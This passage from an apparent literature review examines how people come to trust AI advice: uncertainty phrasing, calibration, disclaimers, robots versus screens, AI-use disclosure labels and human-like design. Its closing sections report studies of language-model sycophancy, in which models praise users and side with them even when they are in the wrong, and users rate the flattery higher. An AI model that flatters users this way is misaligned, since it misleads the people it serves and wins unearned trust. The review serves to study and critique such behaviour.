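| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
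| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People almost never relied on answers that began with "not 100% sure", even though someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say this. The word "maybe" probably contributed. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

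Doubtful wording had a much weaker effect in an earlier preregistered experiment by some of the researchers who tested the invented AI Theta. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which was right on four of the questions. Half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" for some participants, and with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" for others.

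The first-person phrases lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 73%. The impersonal phrases had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But people without any AI were the most accurate, at 74%. Of these people, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's answers without expressions of doubt. The AI seems to have replaced internet searches that would have helped people more than its answers, half of which were wrong.

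The first-person phrases also reduced people's stated willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but hardly changed their beliefs about how trustworthy it was (3.90 and 3.86). The impersonal phrases did not reduce willingness to use it.

The researchers added the phrases at random, so an uncertain answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrases could help only by making people more careful in general. An exploratory analysis compared answers with and without them:

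| Type of phrase | User's accuracy when the AI was right | User's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person: answers without the phrase | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First person: answers with the phrase | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal: answers without the phrase | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal: answers with the phrase | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person phrase expressing uncertainty lowered users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other systems, adding these phrases at random would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4/11.4). For impersonal phrases, the threshold would be about 57%. With a more accurate AI, the phrases are worth adding only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

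### What a model's confidence could tell users

Language models contain some of the information needed to express doubt where it is warranted. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read as its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this with how confident 301 people in the United States were in the model's answers. Participants saw an answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

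One of their measures sorts answers into groups by confidence and checks how far each group's average confidence is from the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are right. She gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and half of them are right. Her calibration error is the average gap between her estimates and the actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

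A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also had a larger calibration error than the models, on the exam questions mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

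Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Participants who expected a model to be as accurate as usual would have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

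In a second set of experiments, the models wrote answers of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers followed this wording, but it also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase. People seem to have taken the extra detail as a sign of competence, as they often do with explanations.

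Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, much as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Participants lacked the knowledge to do better. Across the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time when they rejected the model's answer, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

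Recognising a doubtful answer could still be useful outside the laboratory, where a person can look the matter up or ask an expert. Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so people might still learn to use such wording better over time.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways to discourage people from accepting wrong advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

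Bo and colleagues compared four groups of people who received advice from a model. One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw a reminder to verify it after every piece of advice. A third saw highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The researchers divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A design that only makes people more cautious may lower both rates and leave this ratio much the same.

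The designs tended to reduce overreliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising because the reminder was the same after every answer, so it could not show people which answers were wrong. It may have led them to read the arguments more carefully. But the finding comes from two questions, and people who see the same reminder every day may learn to ignore it.

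Highlighting affected reliance the least of the three. It can mislead because a model may be uncertain about which word to use even when the fact is correct. For example, it may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" in a true sentence, but a high probability to an invented date.

### Wrong answers that users could have checked

People also accept wrong answers that they could check in a few seconds. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer without evaluating it. They used puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

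In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 solved them with a chatbot they could consult. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants with the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

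The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. Like the agreement rate, it counts people who would have given the same answer anyway, and the wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of on their own. Accuracy is a better measure of the influence. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25.

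On these figures, people would benefit from access to the chatbot if it were right more than about 36% of the time (14.3/39.5). Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, but users who defer lose the chance to catch its remaining mistakes.

In their third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for right answers and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% versus 88%). Unlike the people who abandoned Dietvorst and colleagues' model, they became more selective about when to follow the AI.

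The type of task may explain the difference. A person who has learned to be suspicious can check an answer to a puzzle before giving it, but cannot check a forecast until the outcome is known. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the same participants also had money at stake.

### Why reliability is hard to judge from experience

Users learn little about a system's reliability if they never find out which answers were right. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback. Those with access to the chatbot reported average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

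Without feedback, a user may judge an AI by how often it agrees with her. This works badly when the AI is more accurate than she is. Suppose she is right on 70% of two-choice questions, the AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of the questions. If she assumes that her own answers are right, the AI will seem to be wrong about a third of the time, but it is right in 89% of their disagreements. If the AI never made a mistake, she and the AI would agree on 70% of the questions, so she would hardly notice the improvement.

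Even with feedback, a user would need to see many answers to tell a good system from a slightly better one. A system that is 95% accurate has a 36% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right, while one that is 90% accurate, and so makes twice as many mistakes, has a 12% chance. A perfect record on 20 questions is therefore only weak evidence that the user has the better system.

A user in this position can learn more from an independent test with thousands of questions than from her own experience, if the test questions resemble hers.

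## Experiments on tangibility: robots, on-screen characters and AI labels

People may respond differently to equally good advice from an AI depending on whether a robot delivers it or it appears as text. Glikson and Woolley expected tangibility to build cognitive trust. Many of the experiments instead measured whether people liked an AI or did what it asked, often in tasks where its advice could not be right or wrong.

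### Robots in the room

Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both versions, but they were more likely to follow its odd request to throw books into a bin when it was in the room. They also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room.

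Video can make it hard to see what a robot is pointing at, so people who did not comply might have misunderstood the robot. Bainbridge and colleagues checked this by adding three-dimensional information to the video to clarify the robot's gestures. People still complied less than with the robot in the room.

Greater compliance does not necessarily mean greater trust. People may find it harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them, just as a salesperson is harder to turn away at the door than on the phone. Salem and colleagues' participants also followed odd requests from a robot that they rated as untrustworthy. Putting books in a bin is usually a mistake, so the robot's presence may have made people more willing to follow a bad instruction.

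*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots on video or with virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots or characters on a screen, and people saw them more positively. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video.

Li then separated two things that a robot in the room has and a virtual character lacks: a body and a presence in the user's surroundings. People did not respond differently to a video of a real robot and to an animated character, even though only the robot has a body, so Li concludes that presence matters more. Li based this conclusion on counts of how many results favored each side, which give little idea of how large the advantage is. Experiments that find no difference are also less likely to be published, which may make the advantage look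 more consistent than it is.

### When the task is on a screen

A robot's advantage may depend on where the task takes place. Shinozawa and Yamato (2007), in *Effect of Robot and Screen Agent Recommendations on Human Decision-Making*, describe an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2005. Its 178 participants looked at 30 colours and chose between two names for each, such as vermilion and carmine. Some got advice from a rabbit-like robot 30 cm tall, and others from a similar-looking on-screen character with the same voice. The rest got no advice, which showed how often people would choose the recommended names anyway.

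Half of the groups saw the colours and names on a monitor. The others saw the colours on printed plates and chose the names on a box with buttons.

| Adviser | Colours on a monitor | Colours on printed plates |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen character | Influenced choices (p = .043) | No significant influence |
| Robot | No significant influence | Influenced choices (p = .003) |

With the printed plates, the robot also had significantly more influence than the on-screen character. Shinozawa and Yamato suggest that an adviser has more influence when it shares a space with the things it talks about. But the two advisers did not differ significantly when the colours were on the monitor, so the experiment does not show that a robot is less persuasive than an on-screen character about things on a screen.

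The robot's influence may also have come partly from looking at people. Its head turned to follow each person's head, and when the researchers switched this off for another group, its advice had no statistically significant effect. A second robot, which had only a head and neck, also had a statistically significant effect on choices only when its eyes followed people. However, Shinozawa and Yamato do not report directly testing whether tracking increased the robots' influence, and only 14 people saw each version of the second robot.

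Both advisers nodded when people chose the recommended name and shook their heads when they did not. Over the course of the 30 questions, some people may have started to agree just to please the adviser. They had nothing to lose, because the researchers had told them there were no correct answers. The experiment therefore measured persuasion and cannot show whether people would follow a robot's mistakes more often than a chatbot's.

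These results give little reason to expect that a body would make people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) also notes that most social robots do not handle objects to achieve their goals, so their benefit over a cheaper virtual character is less obvious. A tenant with a question about her deposit has to read a lease and a statute, which she may well have open on the same screen as the chatbot.

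### Liking a robot and confiding in it

Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, had people do a health interview with a robot in the room, a robot on a screen or an on-screen character. People felt most positive about the robot in the room, but they told it the least about themselves and forgot more of the interview.

People make themselves vulnerable when they talk about their health habits, so by that measure they trusted the robot in the room least. But they may have held back from embarrassment rather than distrust, because a robot in the room feels more like a person who might judge them. If so, a clinic that wants honest answers about drinking might do better with a plain form on a screen, even if its patients prefer the robot.

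The robot's presence did help in another experiment on health. Kiesler, Powers and colleagues (2008) found that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after receiving health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or an on-screen character. Following the advice was probably good for them. Together with the experiment in which people put books in the bin, this suggests that presence adds to a robot's influence whether or not its requests are sensible.

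Researchers disagree about whether a physical robot seems warmer than an on-screen one. Looije and colleagues (2010) compared a robot that helped older adults look after their health with an on-screen version of it, and found that people trusted the robot more but thought the on-screen version was friendlier. Wainer and colleagues (2007) had people solve a puzzle with a robot's help. Those with the robot in the room found it more attentive and helpful than those who saw it on a screen, but they did not solve the puzzle significantly better.

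All of these robots had limited conversation, but a language model can now give a robot much more to say. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) studied 32 people to compare a social robot run by a language model with text and voice assistants. The robot was better at building a connection and helping people deliberate, but it was worse at communicating logically and made some people anxious. People also expected it to use more sophisticated gestures and expressions, which suggests that giving software a body can raise people's expectations of it.

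### Characters on a screen

An on-screen character costs far less than a robot, and a company can add it to an existing product. Chattaraman and colleagues (2014) found that older shoppers trusted an online shop more when its virtual assistant appeared as a visible character.

The gain may be mostly in emotional trust. In an experiment by Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) on a program that recommended products, a human-like face mainly raised emotional trust, while explanations raised cognitive trust. A human face makes a program both more visible and more human-like, and Glikson and Woolley link human-likeness to emotional trust, so this result does not necessarily contradict their claim about tangibility. To separate the effects of visibility and human-likeness, an experimenter would have to compare the face with an equally visible character that does not look human, such as an animated paper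 clip.

A visible character can make users more comfortable with a recommendation without helping them judge whether it is good, as can an explanation that contains no information. A shop that pays its assistant's designers based on sales would still have a strong incentive to add a character.

### AI that people do not notice

People cannot decide whether to trust an AI if they do not know it exists. For *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*, Eslami and colleagues (2015) asked 40 Facebook users about their news feeds. An algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know this. The researchers then showed participants their feeds alongside everything their friends had posted.

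Many of those who had been unaware were surprised and angry, especially when the algorithm had hidden posts by close friends and relatives. Some had assumed a friend had stopped sharing things with them. They had relied on the feed as a record of what their friends were doing, so when it left something out, they lost trust in their friends rather than in the software.

The anger faded, and by the end of the study most participants were satisfied with what their feeds showed them. When the researchers contacted them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before they learned of the algorithm. They also used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. Learning about the algorithm may have helped them because they could act on what they learned, for example by changing their settings or looking up a friend's page.

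The share who were unaware is a rough estimate. Even if the 40 people had been a random sample of Facebook users, the true share could have been from about 47% to 78%. The estimate also dates from 2015, and many more people have probably heard of such algorithms since.

### Trust in people who say they used AI

Companies in the European Union have been legally required to disclose certain AI-generated content since August 2026, according to Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026). Such disclosures can affect trust in the AI, in the content it produced, or in the person who used it, and a finding about one kind of trust may not apply to the others.

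*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organizations that use AI, including professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers.

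The trust penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. People lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their AI use than when the person disclosed it.

This gives AI users an incentive to keep quiet. Suppose a designer loses twice as much trust if she is found out as she does if she admits using AI. If she cares only about being trusted, she does better to say nothing unless the chance of being found out is above 50%. If she loses only a quarter more trust by being found out, that threshold rises to 80%. A disclosure rule that is hard to enforce would therefore mostly penalise the people who obey it.

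Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to AI use seeming less legitimate, meaning less proper or normal, than doing the work oneself. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they found that people who read about someone disclosing AI use considered that person's way of working less typical, then judged the person less committed to the job and less authentic, and so trusted them less. These concerns have more to do with benevolence and integrity than with ability. Schilke and Reimann left competence out of this chain because people can see AI use as a sign either that someone has better tools or that they depend on them too much.

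Trusting people less because they use AI may sometimes be reasonable. A student who learns that her professor used AI for grading may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the professor did not read her essay. To find out whether the loss of trust is a mistake, researchers would have to check whether it matches any difference in quality between the work of people who use AI and the work of people who do not.

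According to Nielsen Norman Group, Purcell and colleagues also found no penalty when strangers played a trust game with real money. Participants received a message from another player and decided how much to send them. A label saying that AI had helped with the message did not reduce the amount participants sent or how trustworthy they rated the player.

The two results can both be right. In the trust game, a player needs the other to be honest about money, and getting help with a short message is little evidence of whether they will be. A client pays a graphic designer for skill and effort, so learning that a machine did some of the work matters more. Another possibility is that people say they trust AI users less but would not act on it, like the investors who preferred human advisers but gave AI advice the same weight.

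Schilke and Reimann do not know how long the penalty for disclosing AI use will last. In an article for the University of Arizona, they write that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and more reliable. If people object mainly because AI use is unusual, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. Doubts about whether someone made an effort could last longer.

### Labels on AI-generated content

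Labels on content have less consistent effects. The Decoder describes two experiments that Altay and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran with nearly 2,000 people. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false, and even when a human had written it. This was partly because people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

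An AI label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally protects readers only if most of the labelled headlines are false. In Lin and Zhang's study, 433 people rated posts about food safety and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that the label lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, which made people worse at telling them apart. A label shows who or what wrote a post but gives no evidence about its content. Some readers may have taken a machine's involvement as a sign that an alarming rumour was objective.

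In other experiments, labels hardly mattered. PsyPost reports an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them. Licenji and Hoxha's review of 47 studies of AI in news, summarised by Nielsen Norman Group, found no consistent effect on readers. Only ten of the studies explicitly told readers that AI had been involved and isolated the effect of that disclosure, and these also found no consistent loss of trust. But *KI-Moderatoren und der Preis der Kennzeichnung* ("AI presenters and the price of labelling"; Kühnl, 2026) notes that in an experiment at the Free University of Berlin with 1,344 people, disclosing that AI had made a news clip lowered the credibility of both the clip and its presenter.

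Some of these differences may come from how much of the work readers think the AI did. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the reasoning in comments, and trusted those labelled as AI-written less than those labelled as written by a human with AI help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested AI disclosures in news with different levels of detail and concluded that not all of them lower trust, although readers' wish for more transparency can conflict with their trust in the article.

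The surrounding content can change a label's effect too. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some or all of them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this lowered trust in the supposedly AI-written profiles only when people thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. People see such a mix on most platforms, so an experiment that shows only labelled items may underestimate the label's effect.

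Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. When only some posts carry a warning that their content is disputed, people find the unlabelled posts more credible, even after hearing an explanation of how the labelling works. If AI labels act the same way, a platform that detects and labels only half of its AI-generated posts could make the other half more convincing.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings people gave after seeing the content. A label can easily produce a demand effect in these ratings because it is often the only thing that looks unusual.

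### Whether people remember who wrote something

A label can affect later decisions only if people remember it or if it changed what they believed when they read it. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people spontaneously sort content by whether a human or an AI wrote it. Using a method from social psychology, it showed 101 participants statements from different sources and later asked them which source each one came from. If people have noticed that some sources are AIs, they should confuse one AI with another more often than an AI with a human. Participants remembered poorly which content came from an AI, even after a statistical model corrected for guessing.

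The University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that researchers there and at Aalto University also found poor recall among people who had used AI themselves. After a week, they could not reliably remember whether content had come from AI. A tenant might therefore doubt a chatbot's legal claim about her deposit when she reads it, then repeat it to a neighbour a week later as fact.

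People who realise that AI wrote something may not judge it differently. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated dialogues about health, some of them pseudoscientific, and guessed who had written them. The dialogues had no labels that might suggest the source should matter. Participants who correctly identified the AI gave an average credibility rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 among those who thought a human was the author and 4.10 among those who were unsure.

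## Experiments on immediacy and human-likeness, and the emotional side of trust

A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit may find it easier to trust if its answer starts with "That sounds stressful", even though those words don't make the answer more likely to be right. Designers can make a system feel closer to its users by giving it immediacy behaviours, such as listening attentively or offering help, or human-like features, such as a name, a face or a voice. Many products combine the two, but either can appear without the other. For example, a robot that looks like a desk lamp can nod while someone talks to it.

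Glikson and Woolley link immediacy behaviours to cognitive trust and human-likeness to emotional trust. Few experiments measure both kinds of trust, and those that do often find that a single feature affects both.

### How a machine can seem attentive

A robot can show attention by nodding, turning towards a speaker or approaching someone who needs help. A chatbot mostly has to do it in words, by asking personal questions, bringing up something the user mentioned last week, expressing sympathy, or praising and agreeing with the user. Software inside another product may never talk to its users, so it relies on personalisation, as when a map app learns that someone avoids motorways.

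Such behaviour can make a system seem competent as well as friendly. A robot that nods at the right moment seems to have understood, and a shopping program that remembers a customer's budget should make better suggestions. *Human-Human-Robot Interaction* cites research on people in which looking at a conversation partner led to better ratings of both competence and friendliness. Users who never learn which answers were right can also mistake a system's agreement with them for accuracy.

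### Personalisation, well-timed help and responsive robots

Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption of Recommendation Agents*, had people use two commercial programs that recommended products. People who found a program more personalised had more cognitive and emotional trust in it. Emotional trust mattered most for their willingness to let the program decide for them, and cognitive trust was related to that willingness only through emotional trust. People who thought a program was competent apparently also had to feel comfortable with it before they would hand over the decision. But participants rated personalisation themselves, so liking a program may have raised all the scores.

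De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) tested the timing of automated help. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. Some always had an automated aid for recognising targets, some had it only when their workload was high, and some had no aid. Those who had the aid only when their workload was high reported more trust, more self-confidence and less mental effort than the others. This looks like cognitive trust, since there was nothing warm about the aid.

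Experiments with responsive robots deal more with feelings. In *What robots can teach us about intimacy* (2016), Birnbaum and colleagues asked people to describe a personal event to a small robot that did not look human. The robot replied with gestures and written text, which were supportive for some people and unresponsive for others. People with the supportive robot found it more appealing, showed more signs of wanting to be near it, and were more willing to have it as a companion in stressful situations. In a second study, people who had talked to a responsive robot also saw themselves more positively during a later stressful task. In an earlier experiment by Hoffman, Birnbaum and Vanunu, 34 people also rated a responsive robot as more attractive and as having more positive human-like traits.

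These robots gave no advice that could be right or wrong, so the experiments show that responsiveness can comfort people but not that it leads them to rely on a machine. In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues did measure trust. They had 61 high school students interact with a robot and varied how expressive and how vulnerable it seemed. Students trusted the vulnerable robot more and felt more companionship with it. They reported telling the expressive robot more about themselves.

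A robot's mistakes can also make it more likeable. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig and colleagues (2017) had 45 people answer a robot's questions and build things from Lego on its instructions. People liked the robot better when it made mistakes than when it worked perfectly, and they did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. The mistakes had no consequences for them, however, and people may be less forgiving when a faulty robot delays them, for example at an airport check-in desk.

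### Names, voices and human-looking robots

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The mind in the machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People trusted the car with the human-like features most and expected it to perform more competently. Those who rode in it also stayed calmer in a simulated crash that was another driver's fault, and blamed the car less than people in the nameless self-driving car did.

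Competence is a matter of cognitive trust, so human-likeness affected more than people's feelings here. But the car was given its name, gender and voice all at once, and the voice may have mattered most. A car that speaks to its passengers is more responsive as well as more human-like.

Human-likeness can also reduce trust. Złotowski and colleagues (2016) had people interact repeatedly with either a robot built to look like a real person or a more machine-like one. They rated the human-looking robot as less trustworthy and less empathic. Negative behavior, however, reduced trust in the machine-like robot more than in the human-looking one.

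One explanation is the uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human. At that point liking drops sharply, and it recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mathur and Reichling (2016) found this pattern in how much people liked the faces of 80 real robots, and it also affected which robots people trusted in an investment game. The pattern may extend to on-screen bank advisers. When Aubel and colleagues varied how human an adviser looked, the risk people saw in dealing with it did not rise or fall steadily with human-likeness.

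If the uncanny valley exists, an experiment comparing two robots can find that human-likeness helps, harms or does nothing, depending on where the two fall on the curve. People can also have mixed reactions to the same robot. Electronics360's *Study takes closer look at the factors behind human trust in AI*, which summarises Glikson and Woolley's review, notes that people liked human-like robots more than mechanical-looking ones but could also find them eerie.

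A human-like design can also lead users to expect more than the system can do. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic and colleagues (2022) combined customer data from a telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a chatbot if it was human-like, because they had expected more of it. Other customers did not react this way.

People may nevertheless keep trusting a human-like adviser for longer after it makes mistakes. In *Almost human*, de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people increasingly unreliable advice from what seemed to be a computer, an on-screen character or a human. Trust fell more slowly the more human the adviser seemed. This is bad for calibration, because users should lose trust in a failing system quickly. The finding also resembles McAllister's idea that people explain away the lapses of a colleague they have grown attached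 to.

### A financial adviser called David

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) report the largest of these experiments to measure both kinds of trust. They had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either the name "David" or a numbered bot name, either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and either a friendly or a machine-like writing style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations, then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

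The features did not significantly change either kind of trust. But people who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of .39 for cognitive trust and .59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like design affects trust through how human the system feels to each user.

The correlations cannot establish this, because people who are inclined to trust a chatbot may also see it as more human. But the lack of an effect on trust is only weak evidence that human-likeness does not matter, since the features barely changed how human the chatbot seemed. Even the friendly style, which had the largest effect, raised the average human-likeness rating only from 3.71 to 4.00 out of 7. If seeming human raises emotional trust by as much as the correlation implies, the friendly style would have raised emotional trust by about 0.12 points, and even an experiment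 with 1,256 people would miss an effect that small about half the time.

In Reani and colleagues' data, people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in the recommendation, but people with more emotional trust did not. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk, especially if they said they knew a lot about finance. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. The study also collected only ratings, so nobody had to decide whether to put money into the recommended investment.

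### Praise and agreement

Language models often praise their users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy when it goes too far. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied the two behaviours independently while 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either shifted to the participant's side or kept giving both sides, and it either used praise such as "That's an excellent point!" or kept a neutral tone.

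Praise gave people a stronger sense that they were dealing with someone (4.10 versus 3.56 out of 7), and people with this sense had more cognitive and emotional trust. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in the answers. This milder reaction was linked to higher cognitive trust, but not clearly to emotional trust. The paper describes both links as significant, but its confidence interval for emotional trust includes zero (−0.07 to 0.04).

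The combination of praise and agreement seemed less sincere:

| Chatbot's tone | Shifted to the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The numbers are ratings of how authentic the chatbot seemed, out of 7. People may recognise obvious flattery from a chatbot but take subtle agreement as an honest opinion. If so, subtle sycophancy would win more unearned trust, as Sun and Wang warn.

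This finding needs replication. The interaction between tone and agreement was only just significant (p = .033), and it affected trust only indirectly, through ratings of authenticity. Participants also hardly noticed the difference in tone. They rated the praising chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral one 4.81.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

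Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreement from AI affects people's decisions. They first gave 11 language models questions from people seeking advice, and the models approved of what the person had done 49% more often than humans did. For Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

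Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

Approval made people in the live chats 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts (43–62% and 21–28%). In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

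People trusted the approving chatbot more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) measured performance trust, which is close to cognitive trust, and moral trust. The moral trust items covered whether the AI was truthful and had integrity, but also whether it was considerate and had goodwill, so they mix judgements of character with something nearer to emotional trust. In the live chats, approval raised performance trust by 8% and moral trust by 9%. It also made people 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions.

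A friendly, human-like tone had much less influence than approval. It did not affect people's views of the conflict, and its only significant effect on trust was that approval raised moral trust less when the tone was warm. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised both kinds of trust, but the reply influenced their judgement no more than when they thought it came from an AI. A company could therefore make its chatbot more formal without reducing the harm if it still took the user's side.

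The experiments compared an approving chatbot with one that criticised the user, so they do not show that approval raises trust above its ordinary level. The critical chatbot may have lost trust by being harsh. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the participants' conflicts, so some of the people who became more convinced that they were right may have been right. The imagined conflicts give better evidence of overreliance because the approving reply contradicted the readers' verdict, but participants had no real relationship to lose.

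Users' preference for approval can also shape the models. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. Many participants probably did not know they were rewarding flattery, since they often described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair".

### Whether human-likeness mainly affects feelings

This table shows results from experiments that measured both cognitive and emotional trust, including the one in which British adults imagined losing in court after an AI-assisted ruling. For Cheng and colleagues, it shows performance trust and moral trust, which are only rough equivalents.

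| Experiment | Feature | Cognitive trust | Emotional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komiak and Benbasat | Perceived personalisation | Higher | Higher |
| Court rulings | Explanation | +1.40 points | +0.88 points |
| Reani and colleagues | Name, photo and friendly style | No significant effect | No significant effect |
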